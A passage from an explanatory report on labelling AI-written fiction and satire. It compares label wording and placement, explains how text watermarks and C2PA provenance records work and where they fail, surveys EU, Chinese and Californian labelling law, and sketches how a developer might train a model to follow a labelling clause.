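| Specific wording, such as "the bank's failure is invented" | Depends on its position, but makes sense beside a short excerpt | Can spoil a joke or an exercise | Readers may trust the claims it leaves out |
| Before the piece | Usually travels with the headline, but not with a quoted paragraph | Spoils a surprise | Readers forget it |
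| After the piece | Usually survives only in a complete copy | Small, even for satire | People who stop early never see it |
| Outside the text | Nothing | None | Only the user sees it |
| Inside the text | Whatever the copied part includes | The user may have to delete it | The user or a hoaxer does delete it |
| Invented name | Nearly every copy that mentions the name | Small, unless the work needs the real one | The name turns out to belong to somebody |
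| Impossible date or figure | Only copies that include it | Suits satire but spoils realism | Readers overlook it or assume it is a typing error |

The experiments fairly clearly favour specific labels over general ones. A specific label should name the claim most likely to cause harm, because few people will read a list of every invented detail. It should also say that the rest of the piece is invented, or readers may assume that whatever it doesn't mention is true. A label can do both by calling the piece "fiction" and then saying that the most dangerous claim is untrue.

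None of these experiments compared a label before a story with the same label after it. Spearing and colleagues describe a study in which warning people that AI can make errors did not by itself reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written text, but did make a later correction more effective. Together, the warning and correction removed the text's influence. This is a reason to put a tag in the headline and a short explanation at the end of a realistic report that could do serious harm. Satire usually needs only the line at the end, so that readers can get the joke first.

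A label can reach later readers only if it is inside the text, and it is most likely to survive in the sentence that makes the alarming claim. "In chapter nine, the regulator closes the bank" still shows that the closure happens in a book when someone quotes the sentence alone. But this wording turns a fictional news report into a summary of one, so it suits a synopsis or a social media post about the novel better than the chapter itself.

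**Clues within the fiction.** Unlike the other options, an invented name can prevent alarm even if readers believe the report. If a fictional report describes the failure of a bank that doesn't exist, there are no customers to frighten. But readers may still believe the report's general claims, such as a made-up new law that causes the bank to fail.

Clues other than a label have to be absurd enough for readers to notice. In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that people rate a false statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, unless it is entirely implausible, like the claim that the Earth is a perfect square. Even slight plausibility was enough for repetition to have an effect. Few people will come to believe that a pigeon was appointed to a post, however often the story is shared, but a believable figure for commuter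 satisfaction may gain credibility each time it appears.

Readers also miss clues they know enough to catch, as Marsh and Fazio's students missed errors about fairly well-known facts. A frightened customer might not notice a dateline of 31 February in the bank report, even if the novelist finds it funny. A date in the near future, like those in the Citrini memo, is an even weaker clue. Clues can also fail when an AI system extracts a plausible sentence without the absurd one.

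### Sample labels

Request B needs no label by default, but a satirist who wants believable statistics about commuters could add a closing line: "Satire. The pigeon's appointment and the commuter survey are both invented." Readers then know why the article is untrue and that they shouldn't repeat the survey's statistics as fact. "This article was written with the help of AI" would be a poor label, because a reader who already knows that the pigeon is a joke could still believe the survey.

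If the novelist in request C needs the real bank, the headline could begin with "FICTION", and the report could end with "Written for a novel. The bank's failure is invented." Readers who see only one of these will still know the story is fiction, and the ending also explains why it was written. "Some details in this report may be inaccurate" is much worse, because a customer could reasonably think that the bank has failed and only the figures are uncertain. "This bank has not failed" seems more reassuring than the other labels, but the model may not know whether it is true, and it could become false later, so it is safer for the label to describe only the report.

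The worksheet in request F could carry the footer "Classroom exercise in research methods. Do not cite this abstract." The second sentence gives a teacher who finds the page online a reason not to rely on it. "This abstract contains a deliberate mistake" would be a poor choice because it implies that the trial took place and that the rest of the account is sound.

The footer doesn't fully protect the pupils, who could find the flaw and still remember the reading programme as effective. Umanath and colleagues' results suggest that hunting for errors won't prevent this. So before the lesson ends, the teacher should read out the part of the answer sheet that says nobody ran the trial, and add that the abstract is not evidence that the programme works.

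## Watermarks and provenance records: what they can say about a text

Anyone can delete or crop a written label. A watermark is harder to lose by accident because it is a pattern in the choice of words, which remains as long as enough of those words are kept. Developers can also attach a signed record of where a text came from. EU law now requires AI providers to mark their output with some such sign of its origin. These marks could help the bank's customer, but how much depends on what they record and who can read them.

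### How a statistical watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a scheme that many later ones build on. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. The watermark adjusts the scores before each pick:

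1. The system combines the previous token with a key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a fixed share of the tokens, and a "red" list, which contains the rest.
3. The system adds a small constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks a token in the usual way, and the system makes a new split for the next one.

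Suppose the model has written "Customers queued outside the" and the only plausible next words are "bank" and "branch", each equally likely. If "branch" is green, "bank" is red and δ is 2, the probability of "branch" rises from 50% to about 88%. Either word suits the sentence, so readers notice nothing. But after "the Financial Conduct", the word "Authority" might have a probability of 99.9%. Its probability would stay above 99% even if it were red and every alternative were green, so the watermark rarely forces a wrong word.

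Checking a text doesn't require the model. Someone with the key can recreate the split at each position and count the green tokens. A person who knows nothing about the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts, while a watermarked model will use more. The test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where g is the number of favoured (green) tokens counted, T is the length of the text in tokens and γ is the favoured share of the vocabulary. The top line is the excess of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the bottom line is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number normally varies. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of z = 4. According to the formula, a text without a watermark would pass it about 3 times in 100,000.

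Suppose a watermark raises the share of green tokens from γ = 0.25 to 0.5. A 200-token text then has 100 green tokens, compared with 50 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 6.1, so z is about 8.2, which is strong evidence of a watermark, and the detector flags the text. A 24-token text, about the length of a short post saying that the bank has closed and withdrawals are suspended, has 12 green tokens, compared with 6 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 2.1, so z is only about 2.8, and the detector doesn't flag it.

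Both texts have the same share of green tokens, but the excess grows in proportion to the length, while chance variation grows only with the square root of the length. At this strength, a text needs 48 tokens to reach z = 4, though some shorter texts will pass by luck. If each token has an even chance of being green, watermarked 24-token texts will average 12 green tokens, and about 15% of them will have at least the 15 needed to pass.

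Lowering the threshold would catch more short hoaxes but also lead to more false accusations. If the detector flagged any 24-token post with 12 or more green tokens, it would wrongly flag about 1 in 140 human-written posts of that length. The usual conversion from z to a probability understates this rate as 1 in 430 because it relies on an approximation that is poor for short texts. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that the z-test produces more false positives than expected, and it chooses the green list differently, which permits an exact test.

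So the four-paragraph bank report may well be long enough to check, but the one-line summary that people forward probably isn't.

Detection depends on how much choice of words the model had, as well as on length. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 news-like texts of 200 tokens each, this time with half the vocabulary green, and detected 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were texts in which the model had little choice, typically because it was reproducing something it had memorised. Invented stories leave a lot of choice, so fiction should generally carry a stronger mark than a list of dates. But a faint mark isn't a sign of accuracy, because stock phrases and rewriting also weaken the mark.

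### SynthID-Text and who can check it

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which replaces the added constant with a tournament. The system draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities. According to the trade publication PPC Land, several keyed functions then score the candidates, which compete in successive rounds, and the winner becomes the next token. The detector looks for the statistical pattern these tournaments leave.

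The method has two modes, one that strengthens the mark but lowers quality somewhat and one that preserves quality. To test the second, Dathathri and colleagues compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on watermarked and ordinary answers across nearly 20 million Gemini responses, and found no significant difference. The team believed this was the first large-scale deployment of a text watermark, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). The experiment is good evidence that a watermark need not annoy users, but it didn't test whether the mark helps anyone judge what they read.

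Text watermarks are now much more common. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text with Anthropic's own key. (PPC Land reports that Anthropic chose an alternative to SynthID, but this seems to be a mistake for text.) The watermark covers Claude's text worldwide, including output from Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. In a developer forum thread, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a Google staff member first answered no, then checked with colleagues and corrected the answer to yes. OpenAI announced in an October 2026 update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU.

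Most people who receive a suspicious text still can't check it. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, anyone can use the company's detector on images, video and audio, but not on text. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's *SynthID* page had also listed text snippets. Google staff confirmed in a forum thread that there is no public tool for checking text from the hosted Gemini service. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a text detector in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and to businesses that have to check their own Claude output.

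There is a reasonable case for this caution, because a public detector would produce many false accusations from short texts. But it means that a fact-checker may be able to test the bank report while the bank's customer cannot. The fact-checker also has to test for each company's mark separately, since Anthropic's key can't identify text from Gemini. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that companies signing the EU's code of practice must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027, which should save checkers some effort. Even then, finding no mark will prove little, because the text could be too short, heavily edited or from a model without a watermark.

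### Signed provenance records

A provenance record can hold far more information than a watermark. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification describes a record as a set of statements about a file, such as when a program created it. The program that makes the record bundles these statements into a claim and digitally signs it. The record also includes a hash, a short code calculated from the content. If anyone changes the content, the hash no longer matches and software can report the change.

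C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) sets out how to describe AI output. The main field has separate values for work made entirely by a model, existing work that a model has altered, and a mixture of elements that includes AI output. A record can also cover specific parts of a document, for example to show that an AI assistant wrote paragraphs 3 to 5 of a report's first section.

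A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the signer's statements were accurate. A dishonest publisher could validly sign a record stating that a person wrote an article that came from a model.

PDFs and web pages have places to store a provenance record, but plain text has no obvious place for one. C2PA's solution writes the record in invisible Unicode characters, which Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* places after the visible text. According to the documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another program that does this, the C2PA standard recommends this method only where no other is feasible. Constable and Hadley (2026), who work on the Unicode standard, point out in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that the scheme breaks Unicode's rules for these characters,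 although they concede that its design is unlikely to disrupt searching or the display of text.

The invisible characters are meant to survive copying and pasting, and they should if someone copies the whole text into an app that keeps them. But a reader who copies only the second paragraph of the bank report will miss the record, which is at the end. A reader who copies only the last paragraph may get the record, but the check will fail because the hash covers all four paragraphs.

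| Type of mark | Whole text copied | One paragraph copied | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record stored in a PDF or web page | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Record in invisible characters | Kept if the app keeps the characters | Lost, or fails the check | Lost |
| Statistical watermark | Kept | Kept, but perhaps too weak to detect | Kept in the words, so a checker can type them out |

A publisher can also store the record in an online repository, separate from the text. This protects the record, but someone who has an excerpt must know where to look and be able to match the excerpt to the original.

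Neither technology is clearly better. If the novelist's friend posts a screenshot of the report, the provenance record is lost, but the watermark is more likely to survive. However, the watermark carries almost no information, whereas the record could contain a precise account of how the report was made.

### A true report and a hoax can carry the same mark

Suppose Claude writes an accurate summary of a bank's quarterly results for its press office and the report of the bank's failure for the novel. Both texts carry the same watermark, because it depends on the key and the words, not on whether the bank has failed. If both were files with provenance records, both records could correctly list a model as the creator. Neither the watermark nor the records would show a reader which text to believe.

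The mark doesn't reliably show who wrote a text either. Anthropic notes that its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that a detector may find the mark on human writing that Claude only proofread, although Anthropic expects light corrections to leave too little to detect. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. An accurate Spanish news report could therefore gain a watermark when Claude translates it accurately into English.

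An origin mark could still be weak evidence that a report is false if false reports carried it more often than accurate ones. Suppose that 1% of reports about banks are false, and that 60% of the false ones and 40% of the accurate ones carry a mark. A marked report then has about a 1.5% chance of being false, which is too low to justify moving money. If hoaxers mostly use models without watermarks, so that only 20% of false reports carry a mark, the chance falls to about 0.5%, and the mark is slight evidence that the report is true. These percentages are invented, and the real ones will change as newsrooms use AI more and hoaxers respond to detectors, so a fixed rule such as "distrust marked text" is likely to go wrong.

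Origin matters much more when a hoax depends on a false claim about it, as with the employee badge in the food-delivery hoax. A picture of a badge is supposed to come from a camera, so a mark showing that an AI model generated it would be strong evidence of a fake. Anyone can now check images from Google's models and those of its partners for such a mark. The hoaxer's 18-page "internal document" would be harder to dismiss this way, because a real company might well use AI to draft its documents.

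A watermark in a feature by "Margaux Blanchard" would have given editors good reason to ask how the writer had worked, but it wouldn't have shown whether the people quoted existed.

OpenAI tells users that its provenance signals don't identify who created something or why. For requested fiction, the reason it was created matters more than who created it.

### Could a truth label be machine-readable?

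A machine-readable truth label would be most useful to software that handles text before people see it, such as search engines, social platforms and AI assistants. It could also help developers keep invented text out of their training data.

Schema.org's shared vocabulary, which publishers use to describe their pages to software, includes a type called *SatiricalArticle* for articles that are primarily satirical and so "unlikely to be literally true". Brickley (2012) suggested the idea after a friend searched for a satirical story about Mitt Romney, concluded that it looked real, and shared it. The site had a disclaimer on another page, but its code described the story only as an article. Brickley doubted that satirical publishers would use the type, because they presumably get much of their traffic from people who share shocking stories as news, and a label would slow that sharing.

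The type suits request B, the pigeon item, if the publisher is willing to use it. It doesn't suit the Armada entry or the teacher's abstract, which aren't satire. It also applies to the whole article, so it can't show which of the commuter statistics are invented. It is in the page's code, so it is lost when someone copies the text. If Ben Black had used it for his roundabouts story, a search engine that read the label could have treated his page with caution, but the copies on other sites would have had no label.

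News organisations have a similar code, IPTC's *Satire* (2020), in a standard list of genres they use to classify their material.

A different schema.org term, *SatireOrParodyContent*, lets a reviewer classify an image or video in the context where it was published or shared. Under its definition, a satirical video reshared without its context is more likely to count as "missing context" than as satire. That distinction would be useful for text too, because a single permanent label can't describe a bank report that is fiction in chapter nine but misleading in a group chat. But a reviewer has to see the text first, and some customers may already have moved their money by then.

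The C2PA provenance standard has a section for AI disclosures, with fields for the model, the scientific subject and the degree of human oversight. None of these indicates whether the content is true. The standard lets developers add their own fields, so a model maker could add one with values such as "fiction", "satire", "hypothetical" and "classroom exercise". Other companies' software couldn't interpret the field until the industry agreed on its meaning.

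The standard also allows a record to include the prompt, which may be the more promising option. A later reader who saw "Write a news report of this bank's failure for chapter nine of my novel" in the record would learn nearly everything that the screenshot leaves out. The record would also help a developer who wanted to keep invented text with its prompt before using it for training. However, C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information and that developers should have the writer's consent before including them. A novelist may not want strangers to read the plot of an unpublished book, so a short statement of purpose that the novelist can approve would often be better than the full prompt.

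*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes Kirchenbauer and colleagues' scheme as "zero-bit", meaning it can show only whether a mark is present. *BiMark* (2025) presents a text watermark designed to hold a message of several bits. Two bits would be enough to label a text as "fiction", "satire", "hypothetical" or "no label". A simpler design would use two keys, one for requested fiction and another for everything else, and the detector would test for both.

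This is the only machine-readable option likely to survive a screenshot. But the system would have to classify the text before writing the first word and change keys whenever the model moved between the fictional report and a sincere remark about it. Any mistake would be built into the wording. A longer message also generally needs more text to recover reliably, so the label would be even harder to recover from short posts, which are already hard to detect. The bank's customer still couldn't read the label unless companies opened their detectors to the public.

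The model is usually best placed to set the first label, because it has the request. The application developer's software can then attach and sign the record, and the publisher can correct it if the purpose changes. Suppose the novelist uses the bank report as a template for an article about a bank that really has failed. The "fiction" label would be false, and only somebody who knows about the new use could remove it.

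Deliberate false labels are harder to prevent. Someone could pass off a sincere accusation as satire, or discredit a true account of misconduct by having a model rewrite it as "fiction" and then citing the mark as proof that nothing happened. A signature would identify who made the label and might deter a publisher with a reputation to lose, but it can't establish whether the label is honest. Keeping a watermark's key private makes the mark harder for outsiders to forge, but a user can still get a genuine one by misdescribing a request.

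A provenance vocabulary with labels for invented text but none for true text would give hoaxers less reason to misuse it, since they would want to label their work "true" and few would label it "fiction". An AI assistant that finds a "fiction" label should avoid repeating the text as fact and look for other sources. If the field is empty, the assistant should assume only that nobody has filled it in.

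## What the law requires of providers and publishers

The EU, China and California all have laws about labelling AI-made content. Developers have to follow them whatever they decide about fiction, but the laws rarely settle whether a text should be labelled as untrue, because nearly all of them are about whether AI made the content.

### Marking by the provider

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides its duties on content between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Providers include model makers and, often, companies that sell writing tools built on someone else's model. A deployer uses an AI system professionally, as a newspaper or a working novelist might.

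Providers must ensure that their systems' output carries a detectable, machine-readable mark. This applies to text, including fiction and satire, so the fox story and the bank report both need one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exclude a few kinds of output, such as source code and messages that pass only between machines. They also treat grammar correction and translation as standard editing, which needs no mark, but they require one for summaries. Anthropic therefore seems to go further than the guidelines require when it watermarks Claude's translations.

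Companies can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary document that independent experts drew up. Where a format can hold metadata, signatories normally commit to adding both a signed record and a watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark, and plain text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark. The full bank report is probably long enough to need a watermark, but a two-sentence news alert for a character's phone would not be.

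The Code also permits the restricted text detectors described in the previous section. Signatories must normally open their detectors to the public if the public may see the content. For plain text, they may limit access to verified experts until detection becomes more reliable.

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had come into force six days earlier (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). It gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). That grace period has expired (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Deployers had no grace period, so a newspaper that generated an article in July and published it in September already had to follow the labelling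 rules.

A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). National authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so some of the interpretations below could change.

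### Publishing text to inform the public

Deployers must visibly disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission counts a text as published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, so a draft shared with a small writing group doesn't qualify. A text informs the public if it aims to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health, and economic or scientific developments that people may want to debate. The rule covers a weather service's AI-written storm warning but not AI-generated fantasy novels.

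This duty gives the bank's customer very little protection. When the model gives the report to the novelist, nobody has published it. The publisher later releases the novel to the public, but presumably not to inform anyone about banks, so the novel is in much the same position as the fantasy novels. The friend who posts the screenshot does make the report public, but someone who merely passes on AI-made content is not a deployer, and the duty doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity anyway. Nobody in this chain owes the customer a visible label. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve the marks on content they carry, but the screenshot's only mark is a watermark that the customer can't check.

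Even a deployer who publishes public-interest text can leave it unlabelled if a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, not just its spelling, and the Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies. Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories of the Code must set up a review policy and publish contact details for whoever is responsible.

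This exception is the closest Article 50 comes to dealing with truth. An AI-written report on a council meeting needs a label unless a competent editor has checked it. A reader who knew the rule could therefore take the label as a hint that the facts are unchecked, but only a hint, because some publishers will label reviewed articles too, and many people who post AI text have no duty to label it.

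The exception doesn't clearly fit the pigeon item in request B, because an editor can hardly fact-check a pigeon's appointment as head of transport. A sensible authority would presumably accept that the editor knew the item was a joke and had checked anything meant seriously, but none of the Commission's examples of text is satirical. It is also unclear whether the item informs the public. The appointment is a joke, but the complaint about the buses is an opinion about a public service, and communicating opinions counts as informing. A satirical site with a responsible editor can probably avoid this question by relying on the exception, but an automated account whose posts nobody reviews can't, so it would be safer with an AI label.

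If a company publishes the Gore analysis from request E on its website without human review, the law probably requires an AI label, even though the analysis needs no truth label because every claim in it is sincere.

### When a work is "evidently" fictional

Article 50 has a lighter rule for fiction and satire, but it applies only to deep fakes. The Act defines these as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Deployers must normally label deep fakes prominently. If a deep fake is part of an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous work", they must still disclose it, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

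The European Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. People who see the content must be able to recognise what kind of work it is, for example from its style, where it appears or what they expect in that setting. Content that might seem ambiguous doesn't qualify. A deep fake that is both informative and creative is treated as informative, so the ordinary rule applies.

Suppose the novelist's publisher uses AI to make a realistic video of customers queuing outside the real bank. The video would probably qualify for the lighter rule in a trailer that is obviously for a novel, but it would not qualify if the publisher posted it alone with a news-style caption.

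The Commission also says that deployers should consider the audience they can reasonably foresee, including children and people who know little about AI, but need not consider everyone who might see the content after third parties spread it. A deployer who shows a deep fake only to a website's subscribers, for example, need not assume that the general public will see it. This duty is narrower than the duty to foreseeable later readers discussed earlier, because it depends mainly on the channels the deployer intends to use.

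Under the Code, the label for creative work uses the same basic design as other labels, an icon with the letters "AI". The EU's optional versions can add "generated" or "modified". Signatories have more freedom over where to put the label for creative work. On a website, it can go beside the video instead of on it. A cinema or gallery can disclose the deep fake at the entrance, on the ticket or in a leaflet, and a disc can carry the notice on its packaging. The label must still be clear and reach people no later than when they first encounter the content.

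Most of these places are outside the work, so the label is lost when someone shares a clip. For ordinary deep fake videos, the European Commission's Code cites screenshots and clipped fragments as reasons to repeat the icon at intervals where possible. The lighter rule protects less against this so that people can enjoy the work.

Article 50 requires a label of origin, and someone can know that a film's plot is invented without knowing whether the actor on screen ever performed the scene. Wiggin, a law firm, objects that people who watch films or play video games already know the content is fictional. This is a good argument against a truth label, including for the fox story, but it doesn't show that a label of origin is unnecessary. The guidelines partly address the objection by treating many special effects and AI-made backgrounds as unlikely to mislead an audience. A fully AI-generated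 actor, however, probably counts as a deep fake.

The Code states that its labels are not meant to indicate whether content is trustworthy. It also lets signatories disclose more, so a satirical site could put "Satire" next to the AI icon. The earlier evidence on wording suggests that "Satire" would help readers recognize that the content is untrue more than the icon would.

### China's unlabelled copies

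China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, set a stricter default than Article 50. Services that write text for users generally have to add a visible notice that the text is AI-generated. The notice can go at the start, at the end, at a suitable point in between, or in the interface around the text. Services must also put a hidden mark in the metadata of files. The Measures have no general exception for fiction, so a fairy tale from a chatbot gets the same notice as a news summary.

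But users can ask for a copy without the visible label. Article 9 of the measures allows the provider to supply one if the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling and using the content. The provider must keep logs, including who received the copy, for at least six months. It must still mark the file's metadata, and anyone who later posts the content online must declare that AI made it.

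Article 9 covers requests like the novelist's for an unlabelled copy of the bank report, and it has some advantages over arguing about intent. The model doesn't have to assess whether the novelist is honest, and the novelist gets a usable chapter. If the report is used as a hoax, investigators have a record of who asked for it, which might deter a user whose account is in their own name.

Logging helps much less with accidents, because a log doesn't help a customer who has already moved money. It also raises privacy concerns, since novelists may not want a company to keep records of their unpublished work. Logging is optional under the EU's Code, which states that it creates no general commitment to retain prompts.

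China puts more of the burden on platforms than the EU does. If a file's metadata shows that AI made the content, the platform must tell its users. If the metadata shows nothing but the poster declares AI use, the platform must label the content as possibly AI-generated. If the platform merely detects signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected of being AI-generated. These labels indicate only how likely it is that AI made the content.

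Separate Chinese rules on synthetic content, in force since 2023, prohibit using services that generate it to make or spread fake news. This prohibition concerns truth, but it bans fake news rather than permitting it with a label. It is much less clear whether the ban would cover a news report inside a novel, so a developer in China would have an extra reason to use an invented bank.

### California and the compulsory satire label

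California's AI Transparency Act doesn't cover text, so it requires no disclosure for the pigeon item or the bank report. It applies to providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users and can produce images, video or audio. They have to put a hidden disclosure in that content, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 also takes effect.

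Another California law did require something close to a truth label. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, using an AI imitation of her voice. That September the state enacted AB 2839, which restricted deceptive audio and visual content about elections, mostly in the 120 days before a vote. Satire and parody were lawful if they carried a notice that the content had "been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout and be at least as large as the largest other text. Kohls sued, arguing that a notice of that size would fill the screen and ruin the parody.

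California made a serious case for the law. Deepfakes can spread faster than a candidate can answer them, and voters can't take back a vote they cast because of one. The state argued that the law, like defamation law for public figures, reached only people who acted with malice, and that requiring a notice restricts speech less than a ban does. But AB 2839 defined malice as knowing the content was false or recklessly disregarding the truth. Parodists nearly always know their content is false, so this requirement did little to protect them.

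In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck the law down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. Because the law regulated speech based on its content, the state had to show that it served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was such an interest but found the law far too broad, because it covered content likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects, which goes well beyond defamation. Existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright already dealt with some of the harm, and opponents could answer a misleading video with their own speech.

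Mendez rejected the satire notice as compelled speech. Courts sometimes let governments require short factual notices in commercial advertising, but Kohls's video was political expression. Mendez also found that even under that more lenient standard, a notice large enough to drown out the video's message would be too burdensome. In the 2024 order he left in place a spoken disclosure for audio-only content, which suggests that the size of the burden mattered. A law requiring only a small closing caption might therefore have a better chance in court, though a court could still object to requiring any label on satire.

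The ruling limits what the government can compel. It doesn't stop a private developer from adding a "Satire" label by default, or a user from deleting it. AB 2839 covered only audio and visual content, so the pigeon item would have needed no notice even if the law had survived.

### The laws applied to requests B and C

The table assumes that each requested text is long enough to watermark, and that the satirical site and the novelist both work professionally.

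| Rule | Request B: pigeon item | Request C: bank report | What a required notice tells readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU provider's duty | Machine-readable mark | Machine-readable mark | AI made the text |
| EU deployer's duty | None if an editor reviews it and takes responsibility; otherwise possibly a visible label | Probably none in the novel, and none for the friend who posts the screenshot | AI made or altered the text |
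| China's labelling measures | Visible label by default, which the user can ask to leave off; declaration when posting | The same, with a possible problem under the fake-news ban | AI made the text |
| California's AI Transparency Act | None, because it is text | None, because it is text | Nothing |
| California's AB 2839 (struck down) | None, because it is text | None, because it is text and not about an election | For video satire, that it is manipulated satire or parody |

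A developer could therefore comply with every law in the table and still provide both texts without labeling them as invented. If it wants its model to put "FICTION" above the bank report, it will have to adopt that rule itself.

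## Training a model to follow a labelling policy

A developer that adopts its own labelling policy still has to get a model to follow it. The model can omit a label that the policy requires (a missed label) or add one that the policy rules out (a needless label). Very little published research covers training models to avoid either error, but researchers have tested the main training methods on related problems, such as refusing dangerous requests, admitting ignorance and summarising documents accurately. The clause, prompts and rubric below are untested proposals that draw on that work.

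### Writing the clause

Training starts with a written clause, such as this one:

> Write requested fiction, satire and other invented text without a truth label by default. If the text imitates a factual form and makes a claim about a real person, organisation or place that could do serious harm if believed, use an invented name and tell the user. If the user needs the real name, put a short label inside the text. Remove the label if the user asks, unless the conversation suggests a hoax. Never correct the invented facts silently. A label never makes harmful content acceptable.

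OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a useful test for a clause. Given a realistic prompt, one reader should be able to write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rule. "Label fiction where appropriate" fails this test because two sensible people could disagree about almost any story. The sample clause does better, although they could still disagree about what counts as serious harm. It does not cover the light labels suggested earlier for the Armada entry and the teacher's abstract, since neither text poses a risk to a real person or firm. A developer who wants those labels can add worked examples under the clause.

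OpenAI's examples usually take a hard prompt near a rule's boundary and pair an answer that follows the rule with one that breaks it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 edition have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An unlabelled fairy tale would be one such example. Two versions of the bank report, one about a real bank and one about an invented one, would teach more.

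A new clause can also conflict with the rest of a specification. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that set one principle against another, and found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities. A labelling clause could easily conflict with a rule against needless disclaimers or a rule about following the user's format. Before training, a developer could have several models apply the draft clause to a few hundred requests and review the ones where the models disagree.

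The developer should also write down why the rule exists. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining the same tastes in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents attributed these tastes to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took pro-American positions on politics. Similarly, a model trained only on labelled bank reports could conclude that banks are a sensitive subject, or that its developer dislikes realistic fiction. Documents explaining that labels protect people who never saw the request should make the intended conclusion more likely.

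### Matched prompts

The training examples have to show which requests call for a label. A developer can do this by writing pairs of requests that differ in one feature.

| Request | The same request with one change | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A news report of a bank's failure, for a novel that needs the real bank | The bank is invented | Label only the report about the real bank |
| A story about a fox who learns to read | The fox learns to read the news | Label neither |
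| A news report that a real bank has failed, for a novel that needs the real bank | An analysis of what would happen if that bank failed | Label only the report |
| "Take the label off, it's for chapter nine" | "Take the label off so that customers believe it" | Remove the label for the novelist and decline to help the hoaxer |

The fox pair teaches the model that a mention of news isn't enough reason to add a label. Without pairs like it, a model could score well by labelling everything that mentions news, because so many requests for realistic reports contain the word. Most training prompts should need no label, because most real requests don't. If half of the stories in training carry labels, the model may learn that labels are normal.

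The prompts need variety too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained models on scenarios much like those in one of its safety tests, the models did better on that test but not on separate measures of bad behaviour. A model trained only on bank reports might likewise pass a test about banks but still write an unlabelled report that a real hospital has closed its emergency department. The pairs should therefore cover hospitals, airlines, councils and named people, in forms such as press releases and official notices as well as news.

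### Writing the model answers

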